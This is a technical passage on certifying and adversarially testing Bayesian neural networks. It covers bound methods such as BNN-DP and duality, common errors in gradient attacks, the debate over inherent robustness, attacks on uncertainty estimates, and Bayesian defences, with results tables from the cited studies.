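With more than two classes, the decision is certified if the lower bound for the true class is higher than the upper bound for every other class. A lower bound above one half is always enough, because the other classes' probabilities then sum to less than one half. But a smaller lower bound can also be enough. With ten classes, for example, 0.3 is enough if every other class's upper bound is below 0.3.

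Comparing separate bounds on each class's probability can waste information about how the probabilities change together. Suppose an attack can change a quantity $t$ between −0.06 and 0.06, and the averaged probabilities of three classes are $0.45 + t$, $0.35 + t$ and $0.20 - 2t$. The first class ranges from 0.39 to 0.51 and the second from 0.29 to 0.41. These ranges overlap, so comparing them cannot certify the decision. But the first class always leads the second by 0.10 and the third by at least 0.07, so the decision never changes.

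A tester can avoid this loss by directly bounding the difference in probability between two classes. Berrada and colleagues set up their certificates this way, although their formula for robust classification has its sign reversed. When some errors are worse than others, the tester bounds the difference in expected loss between two actions instead.

### Averaging one layer at a time

Weight boxes are also loose because they allow every weight to take its worst value at once. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 inputs, all equal to 1, with independent weights that each have a standard deviation of 0.01. If every weight can move by five standard deviations, the sum can move by 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. But the sum has a standard deviation of only $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$, so five of its standard deviations are 1.4, and most of the range the box allows has practically no probability.

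Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid this by averaging over the weights of one layer at a time, starting from the last. They apply dynamic programming, a technique that breaks a problem into a chain of smaller ones. Let $z$ be the values that enter a layer, with an extra entry of 1 for the bias, let $W_k$ be the random weights of layer $k$, and let $\phi$ be the nonlinear function between layers. For classification, $h$ is the softmax, and for numerical outputs it leaves its input unchanged. Then

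$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_K}\big[h(W_K z)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1} z))\big].$$

$V_K(z)$ is the average output if the last layer receives $z$. Each step back averages over one more layer, and the last step gives $V_0(x)$, the average output of the whole network at input $x$. The equations hold if the weights of different layers are independent, as they are in most Gaussian approximations.

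Each step is manageable because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If the sum has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the next step replaces negative values with zero, the average result is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

For example, take a network with one hidden neuron. It multiplies the input by a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. For a positive input $x$, the formula gives an average of about $1.004x$ after the first two steps, and $2.008x$ at the end. When $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the average output lies between 1.81 and 2.21. If each weight can instead take any value within three standard deviations of its mean, the output of a single network can be anywhere from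 0 to 9.6.

In larger networks the functions $V_k$ are too complicated to minimise exactly, so Adams and colleagues bound them above and below with piecewise linear functions. For each layer they find a region that contains nearly all the probability, and they bound the contribution of the rest separately. They can do this because the tails of a Gaussian shrink faster than a linear function grows. This gives finite bounds for numerical outputs, even though the posterior has unbounded support.

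The softmax step uses the same formula as the weight boxes, multiplying a worst-case value in each region by the region's probability, but its regions contain output scores instead of weights. A digit classifier has ten output scores regardless of how many weights it has.

### A bound by duality, and its limit

Berrada and colleagues had earlier bounded the same average with a method from optimisation called Lagrangian duality. Suppose there are two classes, and let $y$ be the true class's lead over its rival in raw score. The rival's probability is $c(y) = 1/(1 + e^y)$. Assume that $y$ is between −2 and 6 for every network and that its average is at least 3 at every input in $T$. One network could then give the rival a probability of 0.88. To bound the average, we can add and subtract a multiple of $y$:

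$$\mathbb{E}[c(y)] = \mathbb{E}[c(y) + \theta y] - \theta\,\mathbb{E}[y] \ \le\ \max_{-2 \le y \le 6}\,[c(y) + \theta y] - 3\theta.$$

Any $\theta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, so the software can search for the tightest one. With $\theta = 0.11$, the maximum is about 0.66 and the bound is 0.66 − 0.33 = 0.33. The rival's averaged probability is therefore below one half, and the decision is certified.

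The full method does this for every layer, and the added term can be any function, not just a multiple of $y$. Berrada and colleagues prove that the best choice of these functions makes the bound exact. The best functions follow the same backward recursion as the $V_k$ above, so the two methods approximate the same quantity. Berrada and colleagues searched among linear functions because these are easy to handle.

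The example also shows why the method needs bounded outputs. If $y$ could be arbitrarily large, $c(y) + \theta y$ would have no maximum. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's Gaussian distribution at three standard deviations. Adams and colleagues object that the remaining region can hold little of the original posterior, about 0.1% for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. The formula for box probabilities also gives about 0.1% for 2,500 weights.

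The objection matters if the deployed system draws its weights from the full Gaussian. A developer can answer it by drawing them from the truncated distribution instead, for which the certificate is valid. The two distributions may also give similar predictions, because truncation changes only a few weights in a typical network, but the certificate does not establish that similarity, so it has to be tested.

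Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks. For networks trained on a noisy sine curve with two inputs, the table gives the average width of the certified interval for the output, where narrower is better.

| Network | Radius of $T$ | BNN-DP | Duality, cut off at 3 standard deviations | Duality, cut off at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 256 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 92 | 599 |
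| 3 layers of 256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 2,882 | 275,408 |

BNN-DP gives far tighter intervals, even though it covers the whole posterior. But its interval for the three-layer network is also useless, because it is much wider than the range of a sine curve.

Adams and colleagues measured the largest radius within which they could certify that an image classifier's decision stays the same. On digits, the average radius for a network with one layer of 512 neurons was 0.0131 with BNN-DP and 0.0073 with duality at three standard deviations. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the averages were 0.0032 and 0.0016. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 255-step scale is 0.0039, so neither average radius for the deeper network covers a one-step change to the pixels.

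Duality gave somewhat larger certified radii than BNN-DP for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. On pictures of clothing, one such network had a certified radius of 0.00122 with duality and 0.00065 with BNN-DP. The duality radius applies only to the truncated posterior, and it took about 320 seconds to compute, compared with 4 for BNN-DP.

Berrada and colleagues tested their method on Bayesian digit classifiers that had not been trained to be easy to verify. With one layer of 512 neurons and a radius of 0.025, they certified 74.6% of 500 test images, compared with 60.2% using linear propagation alone. With two layers of 1,024 neurons and a radius of only 0.001, the method raised the certified share from 39.4% to 42.4%. Each certificate took nearly nine minutes longer than propagation.

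They also certified how well a classifier's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones under attack. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. For their largest convolutional network, the guaranteed value rose from 0% with the earlier method to 29.5%. Because this is still below 50%, the guarantee does not rule out performance worse than guessing.

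### Certificates for aircraft, digits and road signs

Wicker and colleagues also bounded the averaged probabilities of the aircraft advisory system. They used an input radius of 0.125 in every dimension, instead of the widths of 0.016 to 0.05 they had used for $P_{\text{safe}}$, and left gaps between the regions. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared directly, since a decision bound may be low where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is high only because the bound covers a larger region.

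For networks trained by variational inference, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 0.08, with a maximum of about 0.16. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it averaged 0.11, with a maximum of 0.72. The lower bounds were higher for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the researchers concluded that its networks were more robust. This is fairly weak evidence, because a tighter calculation can also raise a lower bound. Sampled networks have fixed weights, so their bounds avoid the looseness that weight ranges add.

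One experiment on handwritten digits tested a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 1,000 images. The average lower bound for the true class stayed above one half up to a radius of 0.075, but some images may not have been certified at that radius. If 60% of the images had a bound of 0.9 and the rest had a bound of 0, the average would still be 0.54. The share of images with a certified decision would be more useful than the average.

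The road-sign classifier was much larger, with 471,000 weights. They reported certifying 53.8% of 250 test images at a radius of 2/255. Each certificate took about 34 seconds.

In the results for variational posteriors, as in the $P_{\text{safe}}$ figures, the boxes cover almost none of the posterior. The gap between the bounds can't be smaller than the uncovered mass, so the gap for the aircraft system should be almost 1, not 0.08. By the paper's formula, the lower bounds should be almost 0, including the 0.81 for the speed limit sign in this topic's opening example.

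The figures would make sense if the software had rescaled the box probabilities to add up to one, but the paper describes no such step. The figures would then describe an average over a few sampled boxes, not over the posterior. The objection does not apply to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo if the calculation includes every stored network, because it then covers all the probability mass in the list.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers used a small convolutional network to classify chest X-rays and varied the image resolution. The lower bounds fell considerably as the resolution rose, because propagation becomes looser with more inputs. The bounds were still informative at 128 by 128 pixels (more than 16,000 inputs), but at 224 by 224 the researchers could not certify any useful property of the classifier's uncertainty.

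They also gave the X-ray classifier pictures of digits and clothing, and tried to prove that it would stay uncertain under attack. For very small radii, they succeeded much more often with digits than with clothing. Neither is a likely input in a hospital, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would handle, for example, an X-ray of the wrong body part.

### Robust training

Most of these certificates depend on special training. For the digits and road signs, Wicker and colleagues used a robust likelihood from their earlier work. The ordinary likelihood is higher when a network gives the correct label a high probability at each training input. The robust likelihood also depends on the lowest probability the label could have anywhere near that input, as computed by bound propagation. A network whose output might change under a small perturbation therefore receives less posterior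 probability.

For the road signs, this training cut accuracy from 98% to 72%, which Wicker and colleagues consider too low for deployment, but without it they could not certify any image.

That contrast doesn't prove that the more accurate classifier was vulnerable on every image. Robust training uses the same kind of propagation as the certificate, so it favours networks for which propagation gives tight bounds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from networks being easier to verify rather than harder to attack. Running strong attacks on both classifiers would help separate the two effects.

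The 2024 version's accuracy is higher, at 96% on three types of road sign, again with a robust likelihood. But its guarantees hold only up to a radius of about 0.001, which is roughly an eighth of 2/255 and less than one colour step. The networks and classes differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a tester should always read a certified share together with the accuracy and the radius.

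A robust likelihood also changes what the posterior means, because Bayes' rule now combines the prior with a measure of worst-case fit. The resulting uncertainty is no longer that of the original statistical model. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* defines both an ordinary posterior and a robust one, and gives guarantees for each on new data, with and without an adversary. These guarantees concern a model's expected loss over many inputs, so they do not certify the decision at any particular input.

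### The system that a certificate covers

All these methods certify the approximate posterior that the system uses, so a certificate does not show whether the approximation is good. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with potentially catastrophic results.

There is also a gap between the certified average and the one that the software computes. BNN-DP and the duality method bound the average over a whole continuous distribution, but a deployed system averages a finite number of sampled networks. Suppose a certificate shows that the true class has an averaged probability of at least 0.66 throughout $T$. If the system draws $S$ new networks for each query, the inequality behind the earlier sample-size formula limits the probability that their average falls to one half or below:

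$$\Pr(\text{sample average} \le 0.5) \ \le\ e^{-2S(0.66 - 0.5)^2}.$$

This limit is about 0.60 for 10 networks, which is too weak to guarantee much, and 0.006 for 100. It applies when the adversary chooses the input before the system draws its networks.

If the system stores one list of networks and uses it for every query, an adversary who knows the list can search for an input where the average of its networks is weak. The inequality does not cover this case. The simplest solution is to certify the stored list. The weight-box method can do this, as it can for $P_{\text{safe}}$. Adams and colleagues note that their recursion also applies to a finite list, where it bounds an average of ordinary networks. Either certificate becomes invalid if the developer draws a new list.

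### Rare bad outputs behind a good average

An average of 0.66 could mean that every network gives the true class a probability of 0.66, or that about a third of the networks are certain of a wrong class. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that the average is not enough when rare outputs can have severe consequences.

If a system averages its networks' predictions and acts under 0–1 loss, no decision rests on a certain but wrong network alone, and a certificate for the average covers the actual decision. The objection is much stronger if the system draws one network for each query. It also applies if people act on individual outputs, or if the stated loss understates the harm of extreme errors.

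Zhang and colleagues measure this risk with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.25$ it is the average of the worst quarter, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average. For classifiers, their score is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. It runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident wrong one.

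They tested a digit classifier and a clothing classifier with random pixel noise of up to 0.1. The digit classifier scored −0.999 at every level. The clothing classifier gave a very different result:

| Outcomes included | Average score, clothing classifier |
|---|---|
| All | −0.191 |
| Worst half | 0.443 |
| Worst quarter | 0.885 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1. The overall average is on the safe side, but it doesn't show that the worst quarter of outcomes is mostly confident mistakes.

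However, the method draws both the inputs and the weights at random, so its guarantee covers typical noise and holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. An adversary chooses inputs deliberately. If a harmful region makes up one millionth of $T$, a sample of a few thousand inputs will almost certainly miss it, and even if one sampled input falls in the region, the average will hardly change. The score of −0.191 also doesn't show that the averaged decision is correct at every input, because confident correct answers at some inputs can outweigh mistakes at others.

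Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds are tighter than those of BNN-DP. For digits, their interval had a width of 0.1 and took 4 seconds to compute, while BNN-DP's had a width of 1.57 and took 25 seconds. But BNN-DP's interval covers every input in $T$, which is a harder problem. The number of samples needed also rises quickly as the tail gets smaller. With a margin of error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the digit classifier needed 2,520 samples for the overall average and 38,844 for the worst quarter.

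*BaB-prob* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to an input that an ordinary network classifies correctly, and checks whether the network keeps a required margin with at least a given probability. It splits the problem into smaller cases until it can decide. The method suits sensor noise better than a worst-case certificate does, but it assumes fixed weights and does not cover adversarial noise.

A tester who wants to examine the tail at every input in $T$ can use the weight boxes again. In the first two-box example, 0.2 of the posterior was uncovered, 0.3 had a worst-case probability of 0.7, and 0.5 had a worst-case probability of 0.9. The worst half of the posterior consists, at worst, of the uncovered mass and the second box. Its average probability for the true class is therefore at least

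$$\frac{0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.5} = 0.42.$$

This limit holds for any input the adversary chooses from $T$. The decision is certified at 0.66, but the boxes cannot rule out that the worst half of the networks favours the wrong class on average.

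## Testing with attacks on the input at prediction time

When a certificate fails to prove that a decision is robust, the tester can search $T$ for an input that changes the decision. Finding one proves that the decision is not robust, but a failed search may only mean that the attack was weak. Weak attacks have misled several research groups that tested Bayesian networks, because averaging over networks gives an attack more ways to fail.

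Most attacks follow the gradient of an objective, a number that the attack tries to raise or lower, such as the loss on the true class. The software computes how the objective responds to each pixel and shifts the pixels accordingly. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, while projected gradient descent takes many small steps and moves the input back into $T$ whenever a step leaves it.

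### An objective for each question

| What the tester wants to know | Objective of the attack |
|---|---|
| Can an input defeat one sampled network? | That network's loss |
| Can an input change the decision under 0–1 loss? | The loss of the averaged prediction |
| Can an input change the decision under other costs? | An expected utility, or the expected-loss gap between two actions |
| How far can an input move the predictive distribution? | Its distance from the original distribution, or from one that the adversary wants |

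These objectives can push an input in opposite directions. The X-ray system treats a patient when the probability of pneumonia, $p$, exceeds 1/11, so it treats a patient with $p = 0.12$. In a stability test the tester has no diagnosis, so a standard attack uses the most probable class, "healthy", as the label and raises the loss on it, which pushes $p$ up. At $p = 0.60$ the most probable class has changed and the attack counts as a success, although the system still treats the patient.

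An attack on the expected-loss gap pushes $p$ down. The expected loss of not treating exceeds that of treating by $10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$. This gap is 0.32 at the start and turns negative once $p$ is below 0.091. A drop of 0.03 in $p$, which the standard attack would never search for, is therefore enough to send home a patient who may be ill.

### Averaging predictions and averaging gradients

To attack a system that averages its networks, the software has to combine their gradients, and there are two ways to do so. Write $p_s$ for the probability that network $s$ gives to the true class, and use the negative logarithm of a probability as the loss. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

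$$\nabla\Big[-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\Big] = \sum_{s} \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\,\nabla\big(-\log p_s\big).$$

The average of the networks' own gradients gives each of them the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \nabla\big(-\log p_s\big).$$

The first formula gives more weight to networks that still favour the true class. In the second, networks that are already wrong tend to dominate, because the logarithm is steepest at low probabilities.

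Suppose three networks in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 to the true class. Moving the input one unit right lowers the true class's lead in raw score by 1 in the first two networks and raises it by 1 in the third. The averaged gradients point left because the third network dominates the average. Moving two units left raises the average probability of the true class from 0.60 to 0.66, whereas moving two units right lowers it to 0.39 and flips the decision. An attack that follows the averaged gradients would miss this flip, so the classifier would look robust.

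Using too few networks also weakens an attack. Suppose the networks' gradients for some pixel are normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The gradient of one random network then has the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average over 100 networks has the right sign 84% of the time. Errors partly cancel over many steps, so an attack may not need 100 networks at each step. Feng and colleagues used ten per step and found no need for more.

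Gradients can also vanish through rounding. If the true class's raw score is 200 above the next highest, the second class's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attack stops even if the network is easy to fool. A tester can divide the raw scores by 100 during the search and then check the resulting input on the original model.

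Another common error comes from standard attack software, which is designed for raw scores and applies the softmax itself. A Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities, so the software applies the softmax a second time. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.09, which flattens the loss the attack is meant to raise.

### The dispute over inherent robustness

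Adv-BNN, a defence that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a Bayesian network on attacked images. They tested it with projected gradient descent, but drew only one network at each step. In an early correction, *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the test on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, with gradients averaged over several networks. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.07, Adv-BNN's accuracy was 21.1% under the original attack and 8.6% under the new one. An ordinary network trained on attacked images, with better settings than Liu and colleagues had used, kept 10.8% accuracy.

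Retraining Adv-BNN with the stronger attack raised its accuracy to 13.4%, but Zimmermann thought the gain might come from the choice of settings. Zimmermann still averaged gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction, so even 8.6% may be too high.

The next claim was more general. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that, under idealised conditions, the networks' gradients average to zero even when each network has a large gradient of its own. The proof assumes unlimited data, very wide and fully trained networks, the exact posterior, and a prior that favours no weights over others. It has two steps:

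1. Realistic inputs usually occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. In the limit, all the networks agree on this surface and have no loss there, so the loss does not change along it. Any remaining gradient points away from the surface.
2. For each such network, there is another that agrees with it on the surface but has the opposite gradient away from it. Both fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

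This supports the observation from example A that a vulnerable set of networks can have a robust average. Harmful inputs may still exist, because a zero gradient only means that the average is flat at the original input. If the true class's average probability is $0.98 - 2t^2$ at distance $t$ from the original, the gradient is zero at the original, but the probability falls to 0.48 at a distance of 0.5. An attack that starts from a random point in $T$ would find a nonzero gradient.

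Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches the limit and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close one is, but they argue from experiments that practical networks come close enough. They attacked 500 images of digits at a radius of 0.1, using 250 networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Accuracy was 96% under the fast gradient sign method, 97% under projected gradient descent, and 85% when they instead moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

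They took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. But the random images are also in $T$, so accuracy under the worst attack is at most 85%, and projected gradient descent missed a harmful input for at least 12% of the images. A tester should suspect that an attack is weak if random noise lowers accuracy more than the attack does.

An extended version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), added attacks that do not use gradients and reported that Bayesian networks were substantially more robust to these too.

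Feng and colleagues then examined the code for both papers. It averaged gradients, applied the softmax twice and produced raw scores so large that many gradients rounded to zero. The table shows the accuracy on digits before and after they corrected these errors.

| Posterior | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.2% |
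| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Part of the drop may come from the attack being allowed larger perturbations, since Carbone and colleagues give a radius of 0.1 and Feng and colleagues' appendix describes the corrected attack at 0.3. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. However, Feng and colleagues also compared their own Bayesian and ordinary networks over a range of smaller radii and found no significant difference in robustness.

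Feng and colleagues found similar problems in other work. The attack used to test a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues targeted a single random network and took steps thousands of times larger than the radius. Correcting it lowered the defence's accuracy at a radius of 0.16 from an already low 11.4% to 4.2%. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that uncertainty due to limited data could reveal attacked images, but their code distorted the noisy images used for comparison. Feng and colleagues also found the averaging and softmax errors in the attack code for the robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues, and put one network's accuracy on pictures of clothing at about 6% under attack, where the faulty code gave 40%. These errors concern the attacks, not the certificates.

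Feng and colleagues next trained their own networks and attacked them in three tasks: predicting the label, detecting attacked images, and detecting unfamiliar images. For the detection tasks, half the test images were ordinary digits, and the other half were either attacked digits or pictures of clothing. The system first rejected the images it was most uncertain about. Its score was its accuracy on the images it kept, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Perfect detection scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting all the ordinary digits first 12.5%.

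| Posterior, trained on digits | Label accuracy under attack | Detecting attacked digits | Detecting attacked clothing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Variational inference | 0.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

All four networks were over 99% accurate before the attack. An ordinary network of the same design was 1.1% accurate under attack, so the Bayesian networks had no advantage in label prediction. Function-space variational inference, a newer method that approximates the distribution over networks' outputs instead of their weights, did no better.

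In the detection tasks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resisted attacks noticeably better than the other methods. It scored 60.2% on attacked digits, which is still better than random rejection, but the equivalent score for a network trained on images of clothing was 41.3%. Feng and colleagues could test this method only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so its robustness on larger networks is still an open question.

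The detection attack, PGD+, first takes 40 steps to make the label wrong and then 40 to reduce the uncertainty. For several networks, the first stage alone was almost enough, because pushing an image far into a wrong class also makes the network confident. The single-step attack was much less effective. Detection with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still scored 86.7% against it, so a detector that does well against a weak attack can still fail against a stronger one.

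Feng and colleagues don't contest the theorem, which concerns the average gradient in a limit, but they say it does not appear to support the reported experiments. They recommend checking an attack by monitoring the gradients and increasing the radius until the model fails. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can beat guessing, and high accuracy at that radius means the attack is faulty.

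### Point attacks and whole-distribution attacks

The attacks so far aim at a label or at total uncertainty. Arce and colleagues provide methods for any expected value and for the entire predictive distribution, and these need only samples from the model. A point attack moves one expected value towards a target $G^*$:

$$\min_{x' \in T}\ \big(\mathbb{E}[g(x',y)] - G^*\big)^2.$$

The function $g$ describes what the adversary cares about. Setting $g = y$ gives an attack on the predictive mean, and setting it to the difference between two actions' losses gives an attack on the expected-loss gap. The gradient is

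$$2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g] - G^*\big)\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[g],$$

a product of two quantities that the software has to estimate by sampling. Arce and colleagues use separate samples for each, because errors from a shared sample would be related and would bias the product.

A whole-distribution attack starts from a distribution $\pi_A(y)$ that the adversary would like the model to output, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence to it:

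$$\min_{x' \in T}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', D)\big).$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong class, this becomes an attack on the averaged prediction that favours that class. The gradient contains the ratio $\mathbb{E}_w[\nabla p]/\mathbb{E}_w[p]$, and a ratio of two sample averages is a biased estimate of it. To correct this, the software draws a sample of random size, measures how the estimate from the whole sample differs from the estimates from its two halves, and divides this difference by the probability of having drawn that size. Giving the rare large samples more weight in this way removes the bias with a moderate amount of computation.

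For Bayesian linear regression, the answer to a point attack has a closed form, which makes it a good check on attack software. If $\mu$ is the posterior mean of the coefficients, an adversary can move the prediction to $y^*$ within an $\ell_2$ radius $\epsilon$ exactly when

$$|y^* - \mu^\top x| \le \epsilon\,\|\mu\|_2.$$

In the paper's simulated example, the coefficients are about −1 and 2, so $\|\mu\|_2$ is about 2.24. Moving the prediction from −0.5 to 3 should therefore take a radius of about 1.57. The paper reports about 0.3, which does not fit its formula.

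Arce and colleagues also attacked linear models of white wine quality, the heating needs of buildings, and Californian house prices. The adversary tried to make each prediction twice the average response in the training data. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared) between the predictions and this target.

| Data | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
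| Heating | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| House prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

At a radius of 0.2, the attack almost reached its target for house prices, and the model's error against the true prices grew from 0.80 to 2.31. The heating model's predictions were much harder to shift.

In a second test, the adversary's target was a normal distribution with twice the original mean and four times the variance. For house prices, the divergence from this target fell from 4.00 to 0.82 at a radius of 0.2. Increasing the radius to 0.5 did not reduce it further (0.89), but raised the divergence between the attacked and original predictions from 2.85 to 11.35. A report on distributional stability should therefore state which of the two divergences it gives.

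In the most realistic example, a winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, whose Bayesian neural network predicts a quality score $y$. The utility is the value of a bottle, which is $\exp(y^2/100)$ minus production costs. Honest measurements give an expected value of about 1.4, and the winery wants 3. The point attack reached 3 with a radius of 0.5, while the single-step attack needed a larger radius.

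Such an attack would probably be noticed. Even without production costs, a value of 3 corresponds to a quality of about 10.5 unless the prediction is very uncertain, and the scores in the data run from 3 to 8. At a radius of 0.3, the attack already changes one measurement from 0.087 to 0.313 and another from 0.006 to −0.127. Judging by the values, 0 is the lowest measurement in the data, so the second change may produce a wine that cannot exist. A box that kept each measurement within its possible range would have excluded that change.

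The adversary may not need full knowledge of the model. On the same wine data, an attack designed on a different network architecture worked almost as well as one designed on the real network. At a radius of 0.5, an adversary who knew only a third of the training data left the expected value 0.73 from its target, and one who knew only the seven least informative measurements left it 1.36 away. Limited knowledge hindered the attack more in the simulated regression, where an adversary with a different prior and different data never managed to inflate the uncertainty.

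### Raising and lowering uncertainty

How easily an attack can raise uncertainty depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is

$$\sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x,$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. The adversary can't change the first term. The second shrinks as the data grow, so with plenty of data the adversary would have to move the input far outside them to raise the variance much. Even with ten training points, an attack with a radius of 1 did not reach four times the variance at the input that Arce and colleagues examined. With 1,000 training points but two inputs that had a correlation of about 0.98, an attack with a radius of 2 did raise the variance, although it also shifted the mean.

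Classifiers were more vulnerable. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on digits and used its entropy to recognise unfamiliar images, which were letters from A to J. They attacked the digits to raise their entropy and the letters to lower it. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, attacking only the digits made entropy nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the same radius it also removed most of the distinction between the two.

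Averaging probably explains part of this asymmetry. An averaged prediction has low entropy only when nearly all the networks assign high probability to the same class. If ten networks all assign probability 1 to the digit 3, an attack that switches three of them to 8 raises the entropy from 0 to 0.88 bits. To lower the entropy of an unfamiliar image to 0, the attack must make all ten assign probability 1 to the same class. In regression with constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, there is also a lower limit, because no input can push the predictive variance below $\sigma^2$.

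An attack can still lower uncertainty if the perturbation set is larger. Feng and colleagues lowered the uncertainty on pictures of clothing using an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, which allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 8.4 on images of this size.

Some attacks distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal them. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) makes the model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. If a step would change the predicted class, the software halves the step and tries again.

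They measured the damage by ranking images by the model's confidence and averaging the error rate over every share of top-ranked images that a user might keep. For an ensemble of five separately trained networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this average rose from 6.4% to 52.3%, while accuracy stayed at 77.6%. Larger ensembles were slightly more resistant. For one ordinary network, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong after the attack. Monte Carlo dropout was also vulnerable, including when it measured uncertainty by the disagreement between sampled networks.

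The ensemble attack changed each colour value by an average of about 0.8 of a step on the 255-step scale. Saving the image in an ordinary format could round away much of this change, so a tester should round the attacked image before measuring the attack's effect. Attacks without access to the model still raised the ensemble's error measure to 38.1% when the adversary had similar networks to practise on, though they used larger changes, about 6 steps on average.

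The attack also requires the true labels, since the adversary has to know which predictions are wrong. A good substitute model could supply them. Some adversaries don't need them, such as one who wants a lender to be confident about every loan it approves.

Whether this attack changes a decision depends on how the system uses confidence. A system that always picks the most probable class acts as before, but one that refers doubtful cases to a person may now refer cases it classifies correctly and answer cases it classifies incorrectly.

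In the experiments on dropout, when the system measured confidence by disagreement, attacking that disagreement directly did less damage than attacking the class probability of a single network with dropout switched off. A tester can therefore try several objectives in the search and keep the most harmful input, but should always score the attack by the question the test is meant to answer.

### A defence that models the attacker

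Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on the most damaging altered version of each image that the software can find. Galil and El-Yaniv found that this training gave no significant protection against their attack, although at a very small radius it roughly halved the final error measure. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace the single worst attack with a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over what an attacker might do to input $x$. They use this distribution in two ways.

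At prediction time, the reactive defence treats the received input as a possibly altered version of an unknown original, infers which originals are plausible, and averages the predictions for them. In the simplest version, the candidates are the training images, each weighted by the probability that the attacker would have turned it into the received one. This version must store all the training data and compute these probabilities for every query.

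The proactive defence changes the likelihood during training, so that each network must predict the correct label from attacked inputs:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, w)}\big[p(y_i \mid x', w)\big].$$

Prediction is then as fast as for any Bayesian network. The method becomes ordinary adversarial training if the attacker's distribution is concentrated on the worst input and the posterior is concentrated on a single set of weights.

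The table gives results on digits under projected gradient descent attacks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 2. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true digit.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Log loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 14.9 |
| Proactive, one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 67% | 3.6 |
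| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Proactive, attacks from a trained network | 96% | 60% | 4.6 |
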